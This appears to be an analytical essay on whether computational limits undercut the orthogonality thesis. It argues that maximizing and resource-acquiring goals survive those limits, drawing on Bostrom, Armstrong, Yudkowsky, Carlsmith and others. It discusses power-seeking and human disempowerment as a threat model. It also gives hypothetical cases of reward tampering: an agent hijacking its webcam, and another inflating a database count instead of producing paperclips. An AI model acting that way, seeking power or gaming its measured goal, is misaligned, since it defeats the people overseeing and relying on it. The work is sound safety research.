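# Why Resource-Acquiring and Maximizing Goals Survive the Computational Limits on Orthogonality

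## The orthogonality thesis and the limits placed on it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. These agents include a machine far more intelligent than any human, with the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as it can. The paperclip maximizer has since become the standard example.

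People who worry about AI use the orthogonality thesis to argue that high intelligence need not lead a machine to give up a trivial goal. If the thesis is right, a machine smart enough to outwit everyone could understand everything about why paperclips are a trivial goal and still go on making them.

All defenders of the orthogonality thesis allow exceptions. Its main proponents exempt goals that are too big for an agent to store, that are too hard to compute, or that would soon cause an agent holding them to stop being intelligent. These exemptions, called the computational caveats, may cover the dangerous goals, in which case the limits of computation would make AI somewhat safer without any extra effort. Whether they do depends on exactly what the thesis claims and which goals the caveats exclude.

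### Intelligence, goals and utility functions

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Stuart Armstrong, who defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), thinks "efficiency" would be a better word and keeps "intelligence" only because it is the standard term. Bostrom's definition is deliberately narrow. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner, which is all that "intelligent" requires here.

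In the article *Orthogonality Thesis*, on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a machine that can build Dyson spheres (shells of solar collectors around stars) has the same powers whether or not people call it intelligent. He is answering critics who might insist on a richer meaning of "intelligence", under which nothing truly intelligent could want only paperclips.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. An agent with a utility function U looks at each action a open to it, multiplies the number for every possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

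EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the simplest case, an agent whose utility equals the total number of paperclips in the universe. If this agent must choose between a certain 100 paperclips and a one-in-ten chance of 2,000, it takes the gamble because the expected number is 200.

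Having a utility function is a very weak property. *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, points out that any agent that makes finitely many decisions can be described as maximizing some utility function. For example, a man who never lies maximizes a function that scores him 1 if he always keeps to that rule and 0 if he doesn't, so he is a utility maximizer, though not a worrying one. The worry is about a narrower class, outcome-maximizing goals, which score states of the world and for which a higher score is always better.

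Not all agents have a utility function as a separate part. The orthogonality thesis would be trivial for a machine that did, since a programmer could replace one function with another. Armstrong says this won't work for neural networks, genetic algorithms or humans, and most of his defence doesn't assume a separate utility function. As a working test, he counts a system as having a goal if its behaviour leads to similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, a system that ends up making ice cream wherever it begins has ice cream among its goals.

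### Three statements of the thesis

Bostrom's wording of the thesis includes "more or less" twice, which Miller and colleagues read as a sign that he was describing what is typically possible rather than an infallible principle. He also names some "weak constraints". A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take up memory. To count as having a motivation at all, a system may need to connect it to its decision-making, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Minds that can rewrite themselves also face a constraint over time, since an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

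Memory and processing requirements most constrain agents with low intelligence and complex goals, which are not the agents people fear. This is probably why Bostrom called the constraints weak. He was more concerned with the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would acquire moral beliefs and that these beliefs would motivate it to act. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate can support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the motivating beliefs.

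Armstrong writes more bluntly that the thesis "taken literally, is false", and he narrows it before defending it. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, whether directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent. An agent can't function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if writing down its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if checking what the goal is takes twenty years. He gives up the idea that intelligence and goals vary freely over time, and asks only which combinations can exist. Since anyone can make an agent less intelligent, he needs to defend the thesis only for highly intelligent agents. His narrowed thesis is that such agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal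 is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

Armstrong's main argument for the orthogonality thesis challenges those who doubt it. Anyone who denies that an efficient real-world agent could have some goal G must also deny that a human society could design one, even with a million years, enormous resources and every reason to try. They must also deny that any course of training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. These are strong claims to make about a goal like making paperclips. Still, the argument shifts the burden of proof to doubters more than it proves the thesis, and Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved it for agents that people could actually build. For those agents, he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on what their goals could be.

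Yudkowsky splits the thesis into a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, for any tractable goal (one that it is feasible to work out how to achieve), there is some possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or conveniently blind to itself, and it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal.

He explains the difference by imagining rich, eccentric aliens who offer a galaxy's worth of resources for every paperclip. People would have no trouble thinking about how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. On the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally capable agent working for the aliens' pay. The strong form would be false if, say, the first agent could keep its goal only by never noticing how pointless the goal was, and this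 blind spot made it worse at science than the hired agent, which wouldn't have it.

Yudkowsky makes the thesis conditional on a goal's being tractable, but he counts only the difficulty of finding actions in the world that bring the goal about. If it turned out to be peculiarly hard for an agent to keep wanting paperclips, or to build a successor that wanted them, he says this would contradict the thesis rather than show that the goal was intractable. The strong form could therefore be refuted by the kind of instability that Armstrong sets aside when he declines to discuss change over time.

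Neither form of the thesis applies to every agent design. AIXI-tl, a computable version of an idealized reward-seeking agent called AIXI, can only pursue goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, and would not be easy to rebuild to pursue goals about diamonds in the world. Yudkowsky grants this, but he claims only that at least one suitable design exists, so AIXI-tl is not a counterexample.

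Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis holds that intelligence and goals are compatible in every environment, and their weak thesis holds that they are compatible in some environment. The terms keep Yudkowsky's meanings below. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a shorter formulation, that intelligence can serve "any compact goal". The word "compact" implicitly includes the caveat about complexity.

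### What the caveats take out

Yudkowsky's example of a hopeless goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. A hash is a short string of bits that a fixed procedure computes from a larger body of data, and SHA-512 scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing a single bit gives an unrelated result. Nobody could measure the quantum state of the universe. Even if someone could, a given change to the world would have only about a 1 in 2^512 chance of yielding a zero, and 2^512 has 155 digits. Nobody would know how to begin pursuing this goal, however much the aliens offered to pay.

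The hash goal can be written in one sentence, so storing it is no obstacle, and the difficulty lies entirely in the search. A short description lets a goal avoid one of the caveats to the orthogonality thesis, but the others can still apply.

His next case is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. No arrangement of apples can achieve this, so there is nothing to optimize. Armstrong disagrees about goals of this type, or at least draws the line elsewhere. Modus Ponens is one of the basic rules of logic, yet he counts "construct a disproof of Modus Ponens" as a perfectly good goal. The agent would soon see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. The two positions are compatible if one separates having a goal from being able to make progress toward it. A utility function that gives 1 to "both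 even and odd" and 0 to everything else gives every real state 0, so an agent certain of its arithmetic has no reason to prefer one action to another, though an agent slightly unsure of its arithmetic might have many reasons to act.

An urgent desire to be stupid is hard to combine with lasting high intelligence for a different reason. An agent can store this goal and pursue it easily. Armstrong allows that such an agent could start at any level of intelligence, but it would then make itself less intelligent, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent in the first place.

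The orthogonality thesis covers goals that specify results and leave the agent free to reach them however it can. Yudkowsky gives an example that falls outside it, the goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. This goal requires a particular kind of thinking inside the agent, whatever happens outside. Armstrong gives a related mathematical example, an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement (roughly, the true sentence that a given system of reasoning cannot prove) of the being it would be if it were more intelligent, so each gain in intelligence changes what it has to prove.

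With so many exemptions, the thesis may no longer make a claim that could be false. A commenter under the Arbital article raised this problem using circular preferences, such as those of an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders say that such preferences fall outside "goal space", the set of goals the thesis covers. But if goal space means whatever goals a powerful mind can have, the thesis is true by definition and uninformative. If it means whatever goals current theory hasn't yet excluded, further exclusions are likely, and the thesis is probably false. Yudkowsky replied that every argument he knows of that relies on orthogonality still works without circular preferences, since a paperclip maximizer should still be possible, and so should a friendly AI.

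This reply seems right for the dangerous cases, but it defends the thesis only by showing that particular goals survive the computational limits. It does not show that goal space as a whole survives, and the critic's demand for a clearer account of which goals do is reasonable.

### Counting the excluded goals

In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, Lincoln Cannon (2012) objected that Bostrom's constraints are not weak, because they exclude innumerable purposes. For any given agent, innumerable purposes are too complex for it to have, and innumerable purposes would directly or indirectly undermine any agent that had them.

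Cannon is right about the numbers by a wide margin, as a toy world shows. If ten bits describe everything in a world, it has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. A yes-or-no goal sorts these into states the agent wants and states it doesn't. Each state can go in either group, so there are 2^1024 such goals, a number with 309 digits. LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace* gives the general rule that n yes-or-no properties yield 2^n descriptions and 2^(2^n) ways of sorting them.

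Now limit the agent's memory, so that it can hold only goals with descriptions of at most 100 bits. Counting the empty description, there are

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^100 = 2^101 − 1

of these, and each picks out one goal at most. The agent can therefore hold fewer than 2^101 of the 2^1024 goals, which is less than one in 2^923. A more generous limit hardly helps. With 1,000 bits the agent can still hold fewer than one goal in eight million. Most goals have no pattern to exploit, and the only way to write one down is a table with an entry for every state.

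A very short program can encode the goal "as many ones as possible" in either a yes-or-no or a graded version. The yes-or-no version accepts only the state with ten ones. The graded version, which is an outcome-maximizing goal in the full sense, counts the ones and ranks states with more of them higher.

The gap widens as the world gets bigger. The 100-bit limit was artificial, because the full table for any yes-or-no goal in a ten-bit world takes up 128 bytes, which even the cheapest gadget could store. A 40-bit world, the size Yudkowsky uses in his essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, has over a trillion states, and the table fills about 137 gigabytes. In a 300-bit world, the table would need more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Yudkowsky is writing about learning, and he concludes that bounded minds only ever consider highly regular concepts, since nothing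 physical is large enough to go through the others. The same holds for goals. The rule for counting ones barely changes as the world grows, because the only difference is the length of the row it counts.

The caveats rule out nearly every goal but leave the maximizing goal untouched. We can't infer which goals remain from the share removed. Suppose instead that a law of nature excluded only the goal "as many ones as possible". It would remove just one goal in 2^1024, but it would solve the problem if that was the goal to fear.

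Cannon's objection can conflate two claims that Armstrong calls incompleteness and convergence. Incompleteness is the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain large categories of goals. Convergence is the claim that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of human motivations. The count supports a kind of incompleteness on a vast scale, but it doesn't support convergence on anything benign. An enormous variety of short goals remains possible, including "as few ones as possible".

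In one respect, the toy world makes a maximizer's goal easier to specify than it would be in reality. The ones are basic elements of the toy world, but a list of the particles in the real world doesn't identify which of them form paperclips. A real agent has to express its goal in terms of its world model, which is its internal picture of what exists and how things behave, and a short goal may depend on a very long model.

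### Possible and probable

The count also doesn't show how likely a goal is, because nobody makes an AI by drawing a goal at random from 2^1024 possibilities. The claim that an agent with a given goal could exist (the existence claim) is different from the claim that people will probably build such an agent or that one will probably arise (the likelihood claim). Bostrom makes this distinction in a footnote, where he says the thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent some chosen goal. Yudkowsky likewise says that orthogonality implies nothing about what a human researcher would want to build. Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from a specific team using specific methods and aiming for a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mostly a warning to designers that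 high intelligence won't guarantee good goals and that they will have to put the good goals in themselves.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis also make claims about likelihood, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* charges them with sliding from claims about what is possible to claims about what is likely. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to believe it. Yudkowsky at least lists the extra assumptions separately. One of them, which he calls implementation dependence, is that the methods of AI development within human reach are varied enough to produce both AIs that share human values and AIs that don't. This assumption could be false even if the thesis is true,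 and it is much more relevant to policymakers than any fact about the space of all possible designs.

Some attacks on the thesis are also about likelihood. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation between intelligence and values "highly unrealistic". In organisms, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, and what a creature learns depends on what it must do to survive and flourish. An AI that acquired its abilities in a similar way might also have values that are intertwined with them. This doesn't refute the weak form of the thesis, because it doesn't show that a mind with separate intelligence and values is impossible. It has more force against the strong form if the connection between the two is part of what makes minds efficient.

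The orthogonality thesis is one of just two premises in the argument for catastrophic risk that Müller and a co-author call standard. The other is that AI may reach superintelligent levels at which humans lose control. MIRI combines the thesis with the difficulty of aiming AI at the right goals and with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means. In both arguments, the thesis removes a reason to expect that a highly capable system will have good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this point modestly, saying that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power.

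For that purpose, the existence claim need not hold for every possible goal. One dangerous goal is enough if an agent can store it, pursue it effectively and keep it as the agent grows more capable. The same goal must meet all three conditions. An agent could store the universe-hash goal but could not pursue it effectively. An agent could store the goal of being stupid and easily act on it, but doing so would destroy the intelligence that made the agent a concern.

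Showing that AI agents are likely to seek power is harder than showing that they could. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument: (1) by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned agents seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this grows into the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Orthogonality is not one of the steps. It supports the third by giving a reason not to expect intelligence alone to produce alignment, but it doesn't establish how much harder alignment is. Thorstad objects that the argument needs a wide range of agents to be likely to pursue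 power to a catastrophic degree, and he doubts that anyone has shown this.

There is no agreed threshold for "likely enough." In Carlsmith's own version, the probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps, so the probabilities multiply. A computational limit that made the fourth step half as likely would therefore halve the estimated risk, even if it made no dangerous goal impossible.

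## Storing and pursuing a maximizing goal with limited memory and computation

An agent has to express the goal of making paperclips in terms of its world model, so the memory the goal takes up depends on what the model already contains.

### Adding a goal to a planner

Some critics of strong orthogonality take it to be a claim about the length of computer programs:

L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal) + c

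Here L is the length in bits of the shortest program that performs the required function, and c is a constant for the code that connects the goal to the planner. If the formula is right, two equally intelligent agents differ in length only as much as their goals do. Longer agents might also be less likely to arise. If a process chose each bit of a program by flipping a coin, each extra bit would halve the chance of producing a particular program, and an agent whose goal was 20 bits longer would be about a million times rarer. This calculation is at best a rough guide to what training would produce.

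The critics think the formula is wrong, because a goal can reuse parts of the mind that holds it. A mind that already reasons about geometry can store a taste for symmetrical patterns cheaply, whereas a mind with no geometry would have to store the geometry too. A better formula replaces L(goal) with L(goal | intelligence), which is the length of the extra code that the goal takes once the intelligence is in place:

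L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal | intelligence) + c

The new term can be much smaller than L(goal), and it can exceed L(goal) by at most a constant, because a programmer could always ignore the overlap and write out the goal in full. So the critics have a valid objection to the strong form if it means that goals and intelligence are independent, but the overlap can only reduce the storage a goal needs.

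An agent can save a great deal of memory by defining its goal with a concept already in its world model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical AI whose world model contains a long list of categories, with diamond as number 803,844. Twenty bits are enough to pick out any entry in a list of a million. The concept of a diamond might fill megabytes, but the agent needs it anyway to predict how diamonds behave. The goal of maximizing diamonds then adds only the 20 bits and a little code to rank outcomes by how many diamonds they contain.

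A longer goal might also take slightly more work to pursue. In comments under Arbital's article on orthogonality, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that the behaviour of a large system's parts may have to reflect its goal. Even a goal that takes up only a billionth of the system's storage is too large for most of the parts to hold. The system could use a pointer instead, such as "whatever goal is in that envelope", but even the pointer would be longer than the simplest goals. Christiano thinks human values are much more likely than paperclips to cause this problem, but that a small handicap would make little difference. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world and productivity typically varies by a factor of two. A project that is 5% less productive still has about a 48% chance of winning.

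### What a capable planner already represents

Any planner that acts effectively in the real world has to keep track of energy, money, computing power and its own control over events. If its world model already contains these quantities, the goal of maximizing one of them should take up very little memory. Each quantity also provides a scale for scoring outcomes, so an agent that wants more money can score them by the amount of money alone.

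This inference seems right for money, which banks already reduce to a single number. Even there, the agent might want either a large account balance or real purchasing power, and if it can edit the bank's records, it could raise the balance without gaining purchasing power. The inference is weaker for energy and control. A planner can keep a factory running by predicting the charge in each battery and the price of each fuel delivery, without adding these into a total. Its control over people might consist of thousands of separate predictions about who will agree to what. In either case, there would be no single entry for the goal to point to, so the goal would have to include a rule for combining the separate predictions.

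A planner that works among people has to predict what they want, if only to bargain with them or deceive them, so it could store the goal of giving people what they want in about as little memory as the goal of acquiring resources. Resource-acquiring goals would fit in memory, but that is no reason to think an AI would acquire them before any others.

### The diamond maximizer

A short English instruction works only if the listener already has the concepts it refers to. A chemist with the right equipment can follow the instruction "make diamonds". To give a machine this goal, a programmer has to find whatever represents diamonds inside the machine, and for some designs nobody knows how to do this.

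AIXI-tl, the clearest case, is a reward-seeking agent that can pursue only sensory goals. It considers every program shorter than l bits that runs in less than time t, gives most weight to those that best predict its inputs, and chooses the actions they predict will bring the most reward. According to Arbital, these programs are black boxes. People know that a given output is a prediction about the webcam, but they have no general rule for finding diamonds in the computation that produced it. The best predictor might simulate a universe in which a civilization evolves and works out the predictions. Counting the diamonds would then require finding that civilization and reading its thoughts. Rewarding AIXI-tl for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because it could build a device that takes over the webcam and shows it those pictures.

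This weakens one of Armstrong's arguments for the orthogonality thesis. He pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal and observes that AIXI will pursue whatever reward it gets. But in a footnote he sets aside the question of how to measure the goal, which is most of the difficulty for diamonds.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the problem of specifying an agent that would create as much diamond as possible, given an absurdly large but finite computer. He chose diamond because physics defines it crisply as carbon atoms that each share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this arrangement, measured along each atom's own path through spacetime. Yudkowsky considered the problem extremely hard even though the goal lacks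 the complexity of human values and the agent has ample computing power. An easier version described on Arbital, in which the computer sits outside the physical world and the agent has no similar agents to deal with, was also unsolved.

One apparent way out is to fix the machine's internal language in advance. Arbital describes an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms. It represents a carbon atom as the number 6 followed by a list of its neighbours, so a carbon atom in diamond is a 6 followed by four other 6s. Counting diamond then takes a line or two of code. But real atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics, which AIXI-atomic can't represent directly. Its simplest explanation would be that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to make diamonds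 in the world outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in our world.

Arbital's tutorial *Ontology identification* distinguishes between binding a goal to an unknown map and binding it to an unknown territory. AIXI-atomic has a map that its programmers can read, but it fails because the territory isn't what they thought. Ontology change threatens goals for the same reason. A realistic AI would have a more complicated map. It might think about wings when designing aeroplanes and about atoms when doing chemistry. When the tutorial appeared, nobody had proposed a formal way to reason about probabilities across such levels of description.

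A commenter under the same article thinks the difficulty comes largely from the choice of example. Because diamonds are so easy to define, the commenter argues, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and specify what a diamond is in it, an approach everyone agrees is a dead end for more complicated goals. A machine that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same kind of learning to work out what the word refers to under a new theory of physics. The commenter still sees a real problem in getting machines to care about things in the outside world, but finds this a strange way to describe it.

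A limited brain can want something in the outside world. A prospector, for example, wants gold and wouldn't settle for a convincing picture of it, although nobody could write down how the prospector's brain represents gold. Training might give a machine a similar goal that nobody specified. So the diamond problem mostly affects people who want to install a goal they chose. It makes a deliberately built diamond maximizer less likely, but it doesn't rule out a machine that ends up wanting diamonds or money.

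### The alien-offer argument

An agent that has stored a goal still has to work out how to achieve it. In the Arbital article on orthogonality, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who hire a person to make paperclips, and argues that wanting the paperclips would add nothing to this work. The hired person has to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. Both are questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on why anyone is asking. A machine that carries out the policy with the highest number needs only the thinking that the hired person already needs.

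The argument holds only if the hired person's other motives don't help them do the job. People bring curiosity to their work, and a paperclip maximizer doesn't value curiosity for its own sake. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who thinks this difference would hold the machine back is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the machine does. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a competent maximizer will notice that and study electromagnetism.

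His reply is weaker for an agent with little computing power. A maximizer has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to think about, and estimating how many paperclips each line of thought will produce takes time. A person with built-in curiosity skips that calculation. A maximizer could adopt curiosity as a habit after noticing that curious agents get more done, which would probably save most of that time, though exactly how much is an empirical question that the alien story doesn't settle.

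The story also replaces a goal with a belief. The hired person wants wealth and believes that paperclips will bring it. This belief could change as the person learns more about what the aliens count as a paperclip. If wanting paperclips is analogous to being paid for them, the machine's idea of a paperclip might also shift as the machine learns.

The formal support for the argument comes from agents that nobody could run. Arbital cites formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and can maximize any goal. As of early 2017, the most recent designs for agents that could also reason about themselves needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. For scale, 2^(2^n) passes four billion at n = 5. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life must think researchers can make these designs efficient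 for protecting sapient life but not for making paperclips. Christiano, however, thinks the only robust argument for orthogonality is that it probably holds for agents with unlimited computing power, and he points out that this leaves the question of efficiency open.

Armstrong tries to extend his argument from unlimited agents to limited ones. He imagines a super-agent with unlimited resources that wants to achieve some goal by designing a machine that could exist in our world. It would choose the design that best achieved the goal. A best design must exist, at least among programs up to a given length, because there are finitely many of them. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the best program might be a bundle of habits and drives, including curiosity, that outperforms any program with a single explicit goal. This bundle would still have paperclips as a goal by Armstrong's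 working test if it ended up making them from many different starting points, and its lack of a single explicit goal would matter little to anyone in its way.

### Falling short of the best plan

An agent with limited time can't check every plan. Suppose that it has a budget of 10 and can choose among three projects:

| Project | Cost | Yield | Yield per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
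| B | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 23 | 4.6 |

The best choice is B and C, which use the whole budget and yield 47. An agent in a hurry might start with the project that has the highest yield per unit of cost and work down the list. It buys A, can't afford anything else with the remaining 4, and ends up with 30, which is 64% of the best total. With three projects, it could have checked all eight combinations. With 60 projects, there are more than 10^18 combinations, and nobody knows a method that finds the best one quickly in every case.

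The shortcut doesn't remove the agent's reason to gather resources, and in this example it strengthens that reason. If the budget rises from 10 to 11, the hurried agent buys A and B and gets 54, a gain of 24. A perfect planner would also buy A and B but would gain only 7, because it was already getting 47. A shortcut won't always make extra budget more valuable. Still, to have a reason to gather resources, an agent needs only to see that a larger budget would get it more, which it can do without being able to spend the budget perfectly.

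Some shortcuts guarantee a minimum share of the best possible value. Suppose each project fits within the agent's budget on its own. The agent works down the list until it reaches a project that doesn't fit in the remaining budget, then keeps either that project or everything it has chosen so far, whichever is worth more. Together, the two options are worth at least as much as the best combination (here 30 + 24 = 54, against 47), so the better one is worth at least half as much as that combination.

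All this depends on the goal giving credit for partial success. Maximizing paperclips does, because a badly run factory still makes some, but under the universe-hash goal a near miss is worth no more than a wild one. Computational limits therefore interfere least with goals of maximizing a quantity of something, which include most of the standard examples of dangerous maximizers. An agent with such a goal can still plan so badly that it ruins itself, however ambitious the goal is.

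### Goals that no agent can evaluate exactly

Sometimes an agent can't calculate its score. A paperclip maximizer, for example, can't count every paperclip in the universe, but it can try to raise the number it has confirmed, which is a lower bound on the total.

The same approach works for some uncomputable goals. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. An agent that wanted to collect as many stopping programs as possible therefore couldn't always calculate its exact score. It could still run each program for a million steps and count the ones that had stopped. Running them longer could raise the count but never lower it, so even with this approximation the agent would have a use for more computers.

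It can then be unclear which goal the agent has. Suppose an AI tracks paperclips by counting the entries in a warehouse database. While it is filling the warehouse, nobody can tell whether it wants paperclips or entries, because both goals lead to the same actions. Once it learns that it can add entries without making paperclips, it will correct false entries if it wants paperclips, but add as many as it can if it wants entries.

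Both agents are still maximizers, but it matters which one people are dealing with. Adding false entries takes disks and electricity rather than steel, so planning for a steel shortage would not prepare people for an agent that does this.

### Money pumps and coherent preferences

An agent that relies on shortcuts and proxies doesn't strictly maximize expected utility, because it can't do the exact calculation in any complicated environment. Some critics of strong orthogonality argue from this that the kind of preferences an agent has depends on its intelligence. They expect simple agents to be far from ideal maximizers and very intelligent agents to be close to them. This objection offers little comfort, because if it is right, machines will resemble maximizers more closely as they become more capable.

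The usual reason for expecting this is that agents with inconsistent preferences can lose things they value for nothing, in what philosophers call a money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person would pay, say, a cent to swap an apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. They would then have an apple again, as they did at the start, and three cents less.

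The money-pump argument generalizes from such cases. Its first premise is that any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about, and better in no way. Its second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI won't pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such AI will act as an expected-utility maximizer.

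Yudkowsky defends this kind of reasoning in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He grants that a very intelligent machine might sometimes make circular choices because avoiding them is too hard to compute. But humans wouldn't be able to spot those choices, so it may make sense for them to treat the machine as coherent. That seems fair for a machine far beyond human ability, but less so for one only slightly ahead of the people studying it.

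The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the starting point of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. People often cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in its support. According to this theorem, an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms about lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one of them at least as much as the other.
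- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it strictly prefers X to Y, then it strictly prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse.

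The theorem does not cover exploitation or dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, does cover dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows what the argument needs.

Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what he calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

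The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for this case. Suppose the person starts with the egg and a dollar. They swap both for the album, which they don't consider any worse. Then they swap the album for the egg alone, which they don't consider any worse than the album. Neither swap went against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar.

But they don't have to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, someone who had given up the egg and the dollar would keep the album. He shows that the policy blocks every money pump for Completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its later choices. Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a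 book of money-pump arguments in 2022, assumes Completeness when arguing for the other three axioms, so those arguments lose their force too.

Thornley's policy is demanding for an agent with limited memory and time, because the agent has to remember what it has turned down and look ahead through the possible trades. If each of 40 steps offers two choices, there are more than a trillion possible sequences. Complete preferences can also require a lot of computation, since the agent must be able to rank any two options, however different they are. But an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips can rank any two outcomes by comparing two numbers. Computational limits may well favour incomplete preferences in agents that care about many different things, but not in simple maximizers.

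In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that Thornley was using an odd definition of a coherence theorem, and he proved a small theorem of his own. If an agent can't lose money through any series of swaps that ends where it began, and it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, then it won't also pay to go from Z back to X. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. More importantly for AI risk, they agreed that coherence arguments can't show that an AI will have goals in the first place. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that it will, but that they have to come from elsewhere.

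Other philosophical objections concern the claim that advanced AI would avoid exploitation. An agent loses money to a money pump only if someone knows its preferences, has the right goods to offer and wants to take advantage. Such a person could also lie to the machine, and coherent preferences don't protect against lies. Perfect coherence would also use computing power and development effort that could go into other improvements, such as better forecasting. Developers would probably fix the inconsistencies that cost money in common situations and leave many of the others. On this view, competition pushes AI toward approximate maximizing in the situations it often meets, and there is little reason to expect more. A machine could also satisfy all four axioms and still be harmless, like the man who never lies.

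Developers might also train models directly to be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes giving language models synthetic choice problems, checking their answers against axioms of probability and preference, and penalizing violations. This requires no human feedback, and the time needed to compute the penalties grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it usually stays manageable. The training would make a model more consistent, but it wouldn't determine the model's goals.

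*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by contrast, recommends abandoning Completeness. When developers collect human preferences for training, they generally make people choose between two alternatives and don't let them say the two are incomparable. This hides any preferential gaps and can make a rational person seem to make mistakes. Both works are proposals and don't settle what future systems will be like. But if training can push a system either way on Completeness, the outcome may depend more on what developers choose than on the threat of money pumps.

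### How much maximizing the danger requires

The danger requires an agent that keeps preferring more of something and plans well enough to get it when people resist, whether or not it satisfies four axioms. How well it must plan depends on the opposition. An agent that achieves 64% of what a perfect planner could is still ahead of people who achieve 40%.

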